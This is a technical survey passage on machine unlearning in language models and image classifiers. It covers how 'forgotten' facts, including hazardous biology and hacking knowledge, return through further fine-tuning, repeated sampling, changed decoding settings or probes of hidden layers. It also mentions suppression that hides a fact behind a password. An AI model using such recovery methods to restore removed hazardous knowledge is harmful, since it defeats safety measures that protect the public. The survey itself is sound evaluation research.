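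The auditor can put unrelated passages in the prompt before the question about Camila's child and check that "Wyatt" does not come back. The auditor can also state c in the prompt. The network should then be able to use it, because adding a sentence to a contracted belief set always makes that sentence a belief again. A network that cannot use c has done more than lose a fact, because something now blocks it from giving the answer. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) shows that standard unlearning often has this effect. When the prompt of a small Gemma network contained a paragraph based on the answer, the network treated with RMU scored 0.010 out of 1. A modified version of RMU, which also trains the network to use such text, scored 0.605.

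Further training is a harder test. *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025) describes a network that had apparently forgotten a set of news articles but had also become worse at answering questions. Training it on general instructions to repair this, though they were unlikely to overlap with the articles, restored its knowledge of the news along with its general ability. Recovery was less complete in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), where networks that had unlearned hazardous biology and hacking knowledge stayed well below their original accuracy after training on Wikipedia text.

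Deciding which data count as unrelated is also hard. In logic, one can check whether the added rules contain the forgotten atoms. *BLUR* (2025) used training data of varying relevance, none of which contained the answers. All of it reversed unlearning to some degree, and the more relevant data did so more strongly. But a shared subject may not be the main cause. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that the forgotten answers returned after training on sentences about other people in the same format, but not after training on sentences about the same people in a different format. So training on "Priya's child is Tom" might bring back "Camila's child is Wyatt".

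If a fact returns after further training, that does not prove the network had kept it. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) points out that training on retained data can itself teach a network something about the forget set. In the family, a network that learns a and b may come to favour c. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) controls for this in networks that complete knowledge graphs by giving a retrained network the same further training. If the unlearned network then outputs Wyatt 60% of the time and the retrained one 5% of the time, the new data alone can't account for the 55-point difference.

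With that control, further training is a usable test and probably the most revealing of the five, but retraining a network to serve as the control takes a lot of computation. Invented facts reduce the computation, because any network that never saw them can serve as the control. How much the test matters depends on who holds the weights. Once a company publishes them, anyone can train the network further on anything. A company that keeps them private controls any further training, but it still updates its networks, and *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists removal that lasts through later updates as an unresolved problem. The company would therefore have to repeat the tests on every new version.

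## Forgetting defined by what the network says

Developers usually judge unlearning by a network's answers. According to *K-Bench* (2026), methods that change the weights rely on the assumption that answers to test questions are a good enough sign of what the network still knows. A behavioural definition goes further by making answers the only criterion, so that a network has forgotten a fact exactly when its answers do not reveal it.

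Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions*, state this with probabilities. Let $Y(k)$ be the set of answers that reveal the fact k. The network has forgotten k if

$$\Pr[\,y \in Y(k) \mid x\,] \leq \varepsilon \quad \text{for every query } x \text{ in } Q,$$

where y is the network's answer to x and $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance. The network's general ability should also stay about the same. Kim and colleagues apply the condition to any query at all, but no useful network could meet that standard, because a network that follows instructions will repeat "Camila's child is Wyatt" if a user asks it to. The definition therefore needs a limited class of queries, Q, and the verdict depends on what is in it.

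A network that no longer answers a direct question about a fact may still reveal the fact when asked indirectly. In TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors, the father of the author Hsiao Yun-Hwa is a civil engineer. After unlearning with RMU, Llama 3.1 8B produced garbled text when Kim and colleagues asked for the father's profession. When they asked about the father of "a Taiwanese author known for leadership books", the model answered "civil engineer". Over many such indirect questions, RMU reduced leaks by only 6.7% compared with the original network. ECO, a method that leaves the weights unchanged and alters suspicious prompts, reduced them by 11.2%.

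It also matters whether the limit applies to every query or to an average. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay, 2026) uses averages. It requires a network's answers to be acceptable with probability at least $1-\alpha$ on the retained data and unacceptable with probability at least $\beta$ on the forgotten data. If "acceptable" means correct, the network must be right about most retained facts and wrong about most forgotten ones. The paper also suggests grading answers for toxicity, but then the condition on forgotten data would literally require toxic answers. An average is easy to estimate from a sample of questions. But with $\beta = 0.99$, one question in a hundred could reveal c every time, and someone looking for c can keep asking it.

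### How many answers, and compared with what

Because a network usually picks its words partly at random, it might reveal c in only 1% of its answers to some question. The chance that at least one of 100 answers reveals it is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63.$$

To bring this chance below 1%, the leak rate per answer has to be below about 0.01%. An auditor would need about 30,000 answers without a leak to establish such a low rate with 95% confidence for just one question.

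Most tests avoid randomness by always taking the most probable next word, which gives one fixed answer per question and can be very misleading. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) examined a version of Llama 2 that had unlearned the Harry Potter books. Its fixed answers suggested that the knowledge was gone, but it still gave correct answers under random sampling. For 38% of the questions, the researchers could not rule out an expected leak rate above 10%.

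In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) measured how leaks grow with the number of answers. They drew 200 answers to each question and estimated how often at least one of k would reveal the fact. The table gives these estimates as percentages of TOFU questions for a 1-billion-parameter Llama network.

| Network | 1 answer | 8 answers | 128 answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 28.8 | 63.5 | 88.6 |
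| After GradDiff | 26.1 | 57.0 | 83.5 |
| After NPO | 20.6 | 47.6 | 74.5 |
| Retrained without the facts | 16.9 | 38.0 | 62.2 |
| After RULE with GradDiff | 0.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 |

The retrained network never saw the facts, yet with 128 answers it produced 62% of them by guessing. In another of the paper's tests, the question was which bus number would replace route 666 to Hel in Poland, and a retrained network gave the correct number, 669, in one of 64 answers. Even a network with nothing to forget would therefore fail a test with a fixed $\varepsilon$, so the limit has to be relative to the rate of guessing. Measured this way, NPO's 74.5% is 12 points too high.

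Random guessing on a multiple-choice question with four options is right 25% of the time. Ten guesses have a 94% chance of including the right option at least once, but the person asking learns nothing from them, because each wrong option is just as likely to appear. Repeated sampling is dangerous mainly when people can recognize the right answer, for example by trying out a password, or when the right answer turns up more often than the alternatives.

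A leak rate can also be too low. If a network picks the right option 0% of the time, anyone who asks often enough can identify that option as the one it never picks. Such a network would still satisfy the definition, which sets only an upper limit. RULE, the method Reisizadeh and colleagues propose, repeatedly samples answers during unlearning and adds the most revealing ones to the forget set. Its leak rate of 4.1% is far below the retrained network's. Perhaps the network guesses less, which would be harmless, but it may also avoid the correct answers in particular, which requires information about what they are.

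The developer's settings affect the result too. One common setting, top-p, limits each choice to the most probable words, up to a chosen total probability. As Reisizadeh and colleagues drew more answers on TOFU, leaks hardly increased with that total at 0.2 but increased steeply with no restriction, although the weights were the same. A company that runs the network on its own servers can fix this setting, but anyone with a copy of the weights can change it.

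### Stored but not said

A network can also meet the behavioural definition through suppression, where something prevents it from giving an answer it still has. Kim and colleagues' own method, CURE, explicitly uses suppression. The original network drafts an answer, and the system looks up related entries in a database of facts to be withheld. A small add-on then checks the draft against those entries and rewrites it if necessary. This cut leaks on indirect questions by 69.2%, much more than RMU or ECO did. But the original weights are unchanged, and the system also contains a written list of everything it is meant to have forgotten.

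Suppression can also happen inside the weights. To know where the facts were stored, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, trained only the first half of a network's layers on invented names and birth years, until the network answered 98% of the questions correctly. They then froze that half and applied unlearning only to the second half. Accuracy fell to 35% on the birth years to be forgotten, not far above guessing, and was 82% on the others, even though the weights that had learned the birth years had not changed.

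From the outside, a network that suppresses a fact looks much the same as one that has lost it. A larger class of queries might expose the fact, but the network could in principle output it only in response to a password that no auditor would guess. An auditor with access to the weights can search the network's internal representations for traces of the fact, or train the network further and see whether the fact comes back.

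### From savings to the relearning test

The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, in *Memory* (1885), faced the same problem with people. Ebbinghaus argued that past mental states can continue to exist even when they never return to consciousness, and that we know this from their effects. One such effect is that relearning something takes less time than learning it did. Ebbinghaus memorized lists of nonsense syllables and relearned them later. If learning a list takes time $L$ and relearning it after a delay takes $L_t$, the savings are

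$$\frac{L - L_t}{L}.$$

Savings of 0 mean that relearning took as long as learning, and savings of 1 mean that nothing was forgotten. After 24 hours Ebbinghaus's savings were about 0.34. (Murre and Dros (2015), in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve*, obtained similar results from one person who spent 70 hours on such lists.)

Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus' savings method from 1885 is a very 'pure' measure*, show what savings measure if memory strength grows steadily with study time. Let $\nu$ be the strength gained per second. Learning the list produces a strength of $\nu L$, of which a share f is left after the delay. Relearning has to make up the difference, so

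$$\nu L = f\,\nu L + \nu L_t, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad \frac{L - L_t}{L} = f.$$

If learning is steady, savings equal the share of the memory that remains, however long the list took to learn. This no longer holds if learning is not steady, and there is no reason to expect a neural network to learn steadily. Savings can still show that something is left in a network, but they are a poor measure of how much.

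The direct equivalent for a network is to train it on the forgotten facts again and record how quickly they return. *BLADE* (2026) describes a method that left almost no leaks in a network's answers, but its results worsened after one pass of training on the forget set. This result is hard to interpret alone, because any network trained on those facts would eventually learn them. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) therefore includes a retrained network for comparison. Networks treated with gradient ascent or NPO regained the facts quickly. The paper's own method slowed relearning but still fell short of retraining.

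In their relearning test, Deeb and Roger avoid teaching the network the facts they ask it about. They split the forget set at random into two parts, T and V, and apply unlearning to both. They then train the network on T and test it on V. The facts must be independent, so that nobody could work out V from T. Birth years of unrelated people are independent, but a, b and c from the family are not, because a and b together imply c. If accuracy on V rises well above guessing, the network must still have contained those facts, since training on T did not supply them.

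Deeb and Roger ran it mainly on Llama 3 8B, with four sets of facts:

- Years: events of the 20th century and when they happened.
- MMLU: questions from a broad exam, divided into unrelated subjects.
- WMDP-Deduped: 785 questions on hazardous biology and hacking, chosen to overlap as little as possible.
- Random Birthdays: invented people with random birth years, which the network had to learn in extra training.

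They tried RMU, gradient difference (the same as GradDiff) and training on wrong answers, and kept the loss of retained accuracy to 5% or less. Their measure was the recovery rate:

$$\frac{\text{accuracy on V of the unlearned network after training on T}}{\text{accuracy on V of the original network after training on T}}.$$

For the three sets of facts the network had learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, so most of that knowledge was still in the network. The test raised accuracy from 35% back to 83% on the network with birthdays hidden in its first half.

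The recovery rate does not correct for guessing, so low values are hard to interpret. If the original network scores 60%, a network that has lost everything and scores 25% by guessing among four options still has a recovery rate of 42%.

Random Birthdays gave a different result. RMU still had a high recovery rate, but gradient difference and training on wrong answers had rates below 35%, so most of the birthdays seemed to be gone. An early version of the paper had reported that these facts also came back. A reviewer's question led Deeb and Roger to discover that some names appeared twice with different birthdays, and fixing this changed the result. They suspect that facts from brief extra training are only superficially embedded and therefore easier to remove. This is a reason for caution about much unlearning research, which uses invented people and families for the same convenience.

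### Results since 2024

The figure of 88% no longer describes the best methods. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, offer an explanation of why forgotten facts came back so easily. A network can become less likely to say "Paris" after "The capital of France is" in many ways, such as by losing the fact or by losing the meaning of the word "capital". In their measurements, an update to unlearn "The capital of France is Paris" affected "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly as it affected the sentence about France. Later training on other capitals repairs what the facts share, which also restores the fact about Paris.

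Sondej and Yang also found that once unlearning had worsened a network's general performance by more than 0.1%, further training could usually reverse any additional forgetting. What the network had forgotten before that point stayed forgotten. Deeb and Roger had allowed performance to drop by up to 5%. Sondej and Yang's method, CIR, filters out of each update whatever is common to many texts, so that the update changes mostly what is specific to the fact.

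Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, describe the problem geometrically. A network's internal representations vary mostly along a few directions, which many facts share. Ordinary unlearning moves the representations along these directions, and relearning moves them back, often by more than 90%. Under a simplified, linear account of training, the share of the change that relearning reverses along a given direction is about

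$$1 - e^{-c\sigma^2 T},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance along that direction, T is here the number of training steps and c is a constant. If relearning reverses 90% of the change along one direction, it reverses only about 2% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. Xiao and colleagues therefore direct the unlearning towards the minor directions.

They repeated the relearning test on Llama 3.1 8B. The table compares RMU to their method combined with CIR. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

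| Facts | Original network | RMU, before and after relearning | New combination, before and after relearning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hacking | 57.6 | 28.7 → 54.6 | 25.9 → 31.6 |
| Biology | 64.0 | 26.7 → 49.8 | 22.8 → 26.4 |
| Years | 68.4 | 33.0 → 64.3 | 25.9 → 30.9 |

With the new combination, accuracy stays close to 25% even after relearning, and the network loses little general knowledge. It learned the facts in its original training, so the weakness of Random Birthdays does not apply.

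Another recent method also holds up fairly well. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) removed facts about five topics from a network, then retaught it two of them. After 200 training steps, the network correctly answered 3 of 60 questions about the other three topics, and after 1,000 steps it answered 9. Other methods still fail badly. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports on networks that had unlearned both biology and hacking through a method that redirects their internal representations. Training on either subject restored the other, while training on unrelated text restored neither. Hacking questions do not teach biology, so this is strong evidence that the knowledge had only been suppressed. *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) similarly attributes such failures to "spurious suppressors", which block a fact without erasing it.

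But a good result on the relearning test does not prove that the facts are gone. Deeb and Roger point out that if each fact were hidden in a separate place in the network, training on T might not bring V back. This is a particular concern for the newer methods because they target what is specific to each fact. They may have removed the facts or suppressed them one by one, and the test cannot distinguish between the two. Selective removal may also miss the same fact in another language. Sondej and Yang found that an update against the English sentence about Paris affected its Russian counterpart 16% as strongly and its Portuguese counterpart only 4% as strongly.

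### Why contraction can fail the relearning test

The relearning test has an exact counterpart in logic, and contraction can fail it. Suppose an agent believes two of the invented birthdays, t ("Aidan Li was born in 1965") and v ("Alla Nelles was born in 1936"), and has to forget both. It can do this by giving up the sentence "t or v". Since t and v each imply that sentence, an agent whose beliefs no longer imply it can believe neither t nor v.

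The agent's beliefs allow only one world, where t and v are both true. Contraction by "t or v" has to add a world where that sentence is false, and the only such world is the one where both are false. The agent's beliefs then allow two worlds, and it believes only "t if and only if v". If it relearns t, it rules out the world where both are false and is left with the original one, so it believes v again and has learned when Alla Nelles was born from a fact about Aidan Li.

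| Method | Worlds left | What remains | After relearning t |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contraction by "t or v" | both true, both false | "t if and only if v" | v returns |
| Variable forgetting of t and v | all four | nothing | v stays lost |
| Contraction of the list {t, v} by "t or v" | all four | nothing | v stays lost |

The cause is the recovery postulate, which requires that adding "t or v" back restores v. The agent must therefore keep the belief "if t or v, then v", which implies "if t, then v". So every contraction by "t or v" that satisfies recovery fails the test, however the agent ranks its worlds.

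Variable forgetting passes because it removes the connection between t and v along with the facts. A belief base that lists t and v separately also passes, since contraction deletes both entries and relearning t restores only t. Even contraction of a belief set can pass if the agent gives up t and v one after the other. Suppose the agent ranks worlds by how many atomic sentences separate them from the nearest world it currently allows. Giving up t adds the world where only v is true. Giving up v then adds both worlds where v is false, so the agent allows four worlds.

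A suppressed network behaves much like the agent that believes "t if and only if v". One shared block keeps it from giving either birthday, so training on t weakens the block and makes v accessible too. Suppression has made the two birthdays dependent in the network, although they are independent in the world. The recovery postulate is therefore wrong for anyone who wants to pass the relearning test, and contraction of a belief set by "t or v" is the wrong way to express a request to forget both facts.

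### Are outputs enough?

Alkhatib and colleagues argue that forgetting should mostly be judged by what a system produces, because people are harmed by outputs such as a disclosed address or a copied picture. They prefer a network that trained on someone's data but is guaranteed not to reveal it to one that never trained on the data but may still reveal private information about that person. The guarantee can also be a number that the public understands, for instance that private information appears in at most 1% of answers.

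Their case rests partly on the weaknesses of the usual alternative, which is to bring the network close to a retrained one. Similar weights do not ensure similar behaviour. In their tests, flipping the signs of some weights in five image classifiers changed the weights by at most 2% overall but reduced accuracy by 12% to 82%. Training records can also be forged. Other data can in theory produce the same sequence of updates, so a company could present a history that omits someone's data even though it used them. Retraining may not stop the harm either. Alkhatib and colleagues got recognizable pictures of SpongeBob from an image generator that, by the retraining standard, had nothing to forget, because it had trained only on openly licensed images that did not include the character.

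This last argument is convincing for copyright and for dangerous knowledge, where the complaint is about the output, whatever its source. It is weaker for personal data because, as Alkhatib and colleagues concede, data protection law mainly concerns how companies process data. They recommend separate work on protecting the weights. They also accept that a statistical guarantee can fail when the questions people ask differ from those in the test, as they will when someone is deliberately looking for c. They expect statistical methods for changing conditions to help, but these methods require some knowledge of how the questions will change, and someone looking for c has no reason to ask predictable ones.

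A network can also use a fact without revealing it. Suppose a network that decides pension claims still contains c. It rejects a claim because of who Camila's child is, but the applicant sees only the rejection, which could have many causes. The probability that an answer reveals c may be practically zero even though c affects every decision about the family. To rule out such hidden use, the definition would have to compare the network's decisions with those of a system that lacks c.

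The strongest objection to relying on answers alone is that a limit on a network's present answers guarantees little once other people can remove a filter or train the network further. The definition can cover this by also requiring the limit to hold after every kind of further training in some class, as long as the training data neither contain c nor make it possible to infer c. The relearning test checks one kind of training in that class.

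## Forgetting defined by the information left inside

Someone with a copy of a network can inspect its weights or attach decoders to its activations without asking it any questions. A definition of forgetting that protects against such a person has to concern what is inside the network. The strictest such definition requires that the weights carry no information about the forgotten fact.

Information theory measures this in bits. The entropy $H(Y)$ of an unknown quantity Y is the uncertainty about it, which is $\log_2 n$ bits if Y has n equally likely values. The mutual information between Y and the weights W is the amount by which seeing the weights reduces that uncertainty on average:

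$$I(Y;W) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid W).$$

It is zero exactly when Y and the weights are statistically independent.

This gives an absurd result for Camila's child. The child is Wyatt, so Y has one possible value and its entropy is $\log_2 1 = 0$. There is no uncertainty for the weights to reduce, so the mutual information is zero even for a network that names Wyatt every time, before anyone has tried to remove the fact. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) acknowledge a related difficulty in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, which is that information is usually a property of random quantities, but there is only one set of weights.

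### Drawing the fact at random

An experimenter can supply the alternatives by inventing a person and drawing a birthday at random from 365 days. The network trains on text that states the birthday, and an unlearning method then tries to remove it. An observer who knows the set-up but not the date receives the weights. Beforehand, the observer's uncertainty is

$$\log_2 365 \approx 8.5 \text{ bits}.$$

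If an observer can learn only the month from the weights, about 30 days remain possible. This leaves 4.9 of the original 8.5 bits of uncertainty, so the weights still carry about 3.6 bits of information about the date. If they carry none, the observer finds all 365 days as likely as before.

This test also detects a network that stays below a limit on leaks by avoiding only the correct answer. The true birthday is the one date such a network never gives, so the network still contains all 8.5 bits.

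Strictly, every draw needs a new training run. A version that takes less compute trains one network on independent birthdays for many invented people and treats each person as a draw. Deeb and Roger built their set of random birth years this way.

Mutual information describes the whole procedure rather than a single network. Suppose a method overwrites each birthday with a random date. The weights then carry no information about the true birthday. But in one run out of 365, the random date is correct, and the network outputs the true birthday with full confidence. That network still counts as having forgotten the birthday under this definition, which is reasonable for privacy because an observer has no reason to trust this date more than any other. In the other 364 runs, the network gains a false belief, which the information definition allows even though contraction rules it out.

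Mutual information is an average, so it can also hide rare but severe failures. If a method erases a person's birthday perfectly in 999 runs out of 1,000 and fails completely in the other, the average is below 0.01 bits, even though the failed run fully exposes the birthday.

A random birthday is an easy case because no other fact depends on it. To test c, the experimenter would have to draw whole families at random. If the network keeps a and b, its weights still determine who Camila's child is, even if all direct traces of c are gone. Requiring zero information therefore rules out keeping facts from which the forgotten one can be deduced, as deep unlearning does, and it also rules out keeping much weaker clues.

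### Perfect privacy

Database researchers worked out this stricter requirement two decades ago. Miklau and Suciu (2006), in *A Formal Analysis of Information Disclosure in Data Exchange*, ask when someone can publish part of a database, called a view, without disclosing anything about a secret. Following Claude Shannon's definition of perfect secrecy for codes, they require that seeing the view V never changes the probability of any answer to the secret question S:

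$$\Pr[S = s \mid V = v] = \Pr[S = s] \quad \text{for all } s \text{ and } v.$$

Suppose a company gives Bob its employees' names and departments, and gives Carol their departments and phone numbers without names. Bob and Carol cannot work out anyone's number for certain, even together, but if each department has four people, they can guess a given person's number with a 25% chance of success. Protecting a secret therefore requires more than ensuring that it cannot be derived from the view.

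It is also not enough for every answer to remain possible. Suppose the secret is whether Jane works in Shipping and has a certain phone number, and the view shows that Jane works in Shipping and that someone in Shipping has that number. The answer could still be yes or no, but yes is now much more likely.

The family example shows the same difference. A reader who knows only the family rule and considers its seven worlds equally likely gives c a probability of 4/7, or 0.57, because c is true in four of them. If a network has deeply unlearned c by losing b and c but still reveals a, three worlds remain. c is true in two of them, so its probability rises to 0.67. Neither c nor its negation follows, which is all that contraction and deep unlearning require, but the reader has learned something about c. For perfect privacy, the network would have to lose a as well.

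Perfect privacy is hard to achieve even in simple databases. A list of employees' names contains no phone numbers, but it indicates how many employees there are, which slightly changes the probabilities of which numbers occur. In one of Miklau and Suciu's secure examples, the managers' names give no information about who works in human resources, because they treat the rows of the table as independent. A reader who knows that nobody works in two departments can rule out each named manager as a member of human resources. A network with any general knowledge of families would fail in the same way, if only because relatives often share surnames.

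Miklau and Suciu therefore also consider a relative version, which tests whether a new view discloses anything beyond what is already public. For networks, the corresponding test is whether the weights reveal more about the forget set than the retain set does.

### An early definition for networks

Golatkar and colleagues built this comparison into one of the first definitions of forgetting for deep networks. One can infer that a photograph of a face probably shows two eyes without having seen it, they point out, so only additional information should count. Let D be the full training data, $D_r$ the retain set, w the trained weights and S the procedure that scrubs them. The observer computes some function f of the result. Forgetting requires

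$$\text{KL}\big(P(f(S(w)) \mid D)\;\|\;P(f(S_0(w)) \mid D_r)\big) = 0,$$

where $S_0$ is any procedure that does not depend on the forget set. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero only if two probability distributions are the same. The probabilities come from the randomness of training and scrubbing. If the divergence is zero, the observer cannot tell whether the network ever trained on the forgotten data.

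The definition also limits the mutual information between the output of f and any property Y of the forget set, such as a randomly drawn birthday. This information is at most the divergence averaged over possible forget sets. Comparing the distributions of the weights covers every f at once, because no calculation on the weights can increase the divergence.

A method can meet this condition by setting every weight to the same constant, which forgets everything. Golatkar and colleagues therefore minimize the error on the retained data plus a multiple of the divergence. They derive an exact scrubbing procedure for networks whose training error is a quadratic function of the weights. Real networks do not satisfy this assumption, so in practice the researchers also add noise to the weights, mostly in directions that matter little for the retained data. The definition is now mainly of historical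 interest for large networks, because nobody can estimate the distribution of billions of weights from a handful of training runs.

### Weaker observers

Mutual information assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. An encrypted message has as much mutual information with its subject as the plain text does, since unlimited computation could decrypt it, but without the key it tells a real reader nothing. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, therefore restrict the observer to a class $\mathcal{V}$ of decoders. Usable information is the improvement that the best decoder in the class gets from seeing X:

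$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X),$$

where $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$ is the lowest average value of $-\log_2$ of the probability a decoder gives the correct answer, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is the same for decoders that ignore X. If the best decoder always gives the true birthday a probability of 1/30, the usable information is 3.6 bits. With every possible decoder in the class, usable information equals mutual information.

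Unlike mutual information, usable information can be estimated reliably from samples if the class of predictors is simple enough. It can also grow through computation, as when decrypting a message makes its contents usable. This is a problem for erasure, because finding zero usable information for one class doesn't guarantee zero for a larger class. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, a 2026 paper, notes that a highly nonlinear encoding can hold a lot of total information but little usable information.

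Researchers most often study linear probes, which multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) defines activations X as linearly guarding a label Z if, for every convex measure of error (such as squared error), no linear probe predicts Z from X with lower average error than the best constant guess. It proves that this holds exactly when the average of X is the same for every value of Z.

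The proof rests on the fact that a convex error, averaged over the cases in a group, is never less than the error at the group's average. If all the groups have the same average, a linear probe can do no better than if every case were at that point, so it can't beat the best constant guess.

The LEACE method makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible, measured by the mean squared change:

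$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - E[X]).$$

Here W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, P picks out the directions that correlate with the label, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. For a yes-or-no label, this removes at most one direction.

Suppose the label is whether a birthday falls in the first half of the year, and a network represents each person with two activations:

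| Half of the year | Activations $(x_1, x_2)$ | Average | $x_1 x_2$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | (1, 1) or (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | 1 |
| Second | (1, −1) or (−1, 1) | (0, 0) | −1 |

If all four points are equally common, the average activations are the same for both label values, so the label is linearly guarded and LEACE changes nothing. But a nonlinear probe that multiplies the two activations always predicts the label correctly, so the activations contain the whole bit even though a linear probe can use none of it.

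A linear probe that answers "first half" whenever $x_1 + x_2$ is above 1 still gets three of the four points right, while a constant guess gets two. This does not contradict the theorem, because the share of wrong answers is not a convex measure of error. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a similar point about a score based on ranking.

A network's own output layer can also recover linearly erased information. It usually computes a linear score for each possible answer, then uses a nonlinear function to turn the scores into probabilities. With four answers, one for each corner of the example, the highest score identifies the corner and therefore the half of the year. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) uses a similar two-dimensional example to correct earlier work, which assumed that linear erasure also prevents leaks through such classifiers.

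### What probes find after unlearning

Several papers from 2026 train probes on networks whose outputs no longer show the forgotten material. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (Gao, Unal and colleagues, 2026) and *Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) both take classifiers trained on the ten classes of pictures in CIFAR-10 and make them forget one class, such as aeroplanes. They then freeze every layer except the last, which they replace with a new linear layer trained on labelled pictures of all ten classes. The table gives the new layer's accuracy on the forgotten class, in percent. Before the last layer was replaced, every unlearned network in the table recognized at most 0.5% of the pictures in that class.

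| Network | Gao and colleagues | Yong and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 94.0 | 98.2 |
| Retrained without the class | 77.4 | 45.1 |
| SCRUB | 74.8 | 46.0 |
| UNSIR | 85.3 | 54.2 |
| Random labels | 92.5 | not tested |
| SSD | not tested | 70.2 |
| POUR-P | not tested | 83.4 |

The second row is the most important because it shows that a probe can recognize 45% or 77% of aeroplanes using a network that never trained on them. The probe learns what aeroplanes look like from its own training pictures, using features such as edges and wings that the network needed for birds and ships, so high accuracy alone does not show that anything survived unlearning. For random labels, a method that trains the network on wrong labels, the relevant figure is the 15 points above the retrained network. SCRUB leaves almost no excess in either study. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, Gao and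 colleagues found 85.2% for the retrained network and 79.0% for random labels.

The two retrained networks are of the same type, but their results on the same pictures differ by 32 points, which suggests that much depends on how each was trained and probed. Probe results from different studies therefore cannot be compared directly.

Gao and colleagues also provide evidence that doesn't depend on a probe. When they applied the unlearning methods to the last layer alone, accuracy on the removed class fell to about zero in most cases, with little loss on the other classes. The earlier layers did not change, so the methods had altered the outputs without erasing anything from the representations in those layers.

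Facts make a better test than pictures, because a question such as "When was this person born?" does not contain the answer. In *Do LLMs Really Forget? Hidden-State Leakage in Model Unlearning and How to Fix it*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) attached a decoder to each layer of three language models after unlearning. Each decoder started as a copy of the model's output layer, was trained on 80% of the forgotten questions and answers, and was then tested on the other 20%. This resembles the relearning test, except that only the decoder is trained.

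In one example, where the correct answer was 2005, the network output 2004 after NPO, but a decoder three layers below the last one still produced 2005. On questions about hazardous biology, gradient difference, NPO and SimNPO had leak scores close to zero at the output, but the decoders recovered substantial content. RMU had looked robust in earlier tests with linear probes on multiple-choice questions but leaked heavily to these text-generating decoders, so whether it had erased anything depended on the observer.

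These experiments lack a retrained network for comparison, which is a serious gap. A decoder trained on most of the forget set could learn which kinds of answer are common and guess an easy year like 2005 from that alone.

Reisizadeh and colleagues also explain how the last hidden layer can hold information about a fact that the output barely reflects. Adding the same amount to every word's score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a fact has little effect on the output if it lies along a direction in that layer that shifts all the scores almost equally. Under their assumptions, the information in the output is at most $\varepsilon^2$ times the variance of the fact's position along that direction, where $\varepsilon$ measures how unequally the scores shift. The information in the hidden layer does not depend on $\varepsilon$.

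### Removing information from the representations

Reisizadeh and colleagues' method, PARS, trains the network to defeat decoders at four layers at once. This helps, but the network is still far from containing zero information about the facts. On invented author biographies, the share of questions for which at least one of 64 answers revealed the fact fell from 84.3% to 73.7%, compared with 75.9% for NPO. On news articles, verbatim recall after relearning scored 26.8, compared with 41.5 for NPO.

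Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Representation Unlearning*, compress the representations instead. They insert a small additional layer near the end of an image classifier. Training pushes it to leave retained pictures where they were and to move forgotten ones towards the average of all the data. If every forgotten picture landed on exactly the same point, the layer's output would carry no information about which of them the network had received. (It might still reveal that the picture was a forgotten one, if no retained picture landed there.)

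Unlearning five classes from CIFAR-100 reduced accuracy on those classes from 71.2% to 0.2%, and accuracy on the others only from 73.8% to 73.4%. On a larger set of images, the method was 233 times faster than retraining. It was much less effective at removing individual examples. After it was used to remove a random tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images, an attack that guesses whether an image was in the training data was right 57.7% of the time, compared with 58.0% before unlearning and 54.2% on a retrained network.

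All the original weights also remain in place, so this network has forgotten nothing by the definition in terms of weights. Almudévar and Ortega say that the representation below the new layer still encodes the forget set and that their method protects only against people who cannot inspect the network's internals.

### Information that nothing uses

A network's weights can carry information about a fact without the network knowing that fact. For example, an engineer could write a birthday into the last nine binary digits of a single weight, since nine digits can distinguish 512 dates. The weights would then carry all 8.5 bits of information in the birthday, but the change would be too small to have any practical effect on the outputs. It would be odd to say that the network knows the birthday, because it never learned the date from any text and cannot use it to answer a question.

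Yong and colleagues construct a less artificial case. They take a retrained network and shift its activations for every forgotten picture by a fixed amount, in a direction that does not affect the output layer's results. The modified network gives the same outputs as the retrained one on all the training data, but a linear probe can detect the shift. Herrmann and Levinstein require a belief to affect what the system does, so by their standard this residue is not a belief. Belrose and colleagues similarly hold that a model uses a concept only if its outputs carry significant information about that concept.

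However, a small change to the output layer could bring an unused direction into use, and further training might make that change by accident. Yong and colleagues used five pictures to reteach the missing class to networks whose answers had shown equally little knowledge of it. Those treated with SSD reached 90% accuracy after 25 to 35 passes, while the retrained networks that reached that level took 44 to 48.

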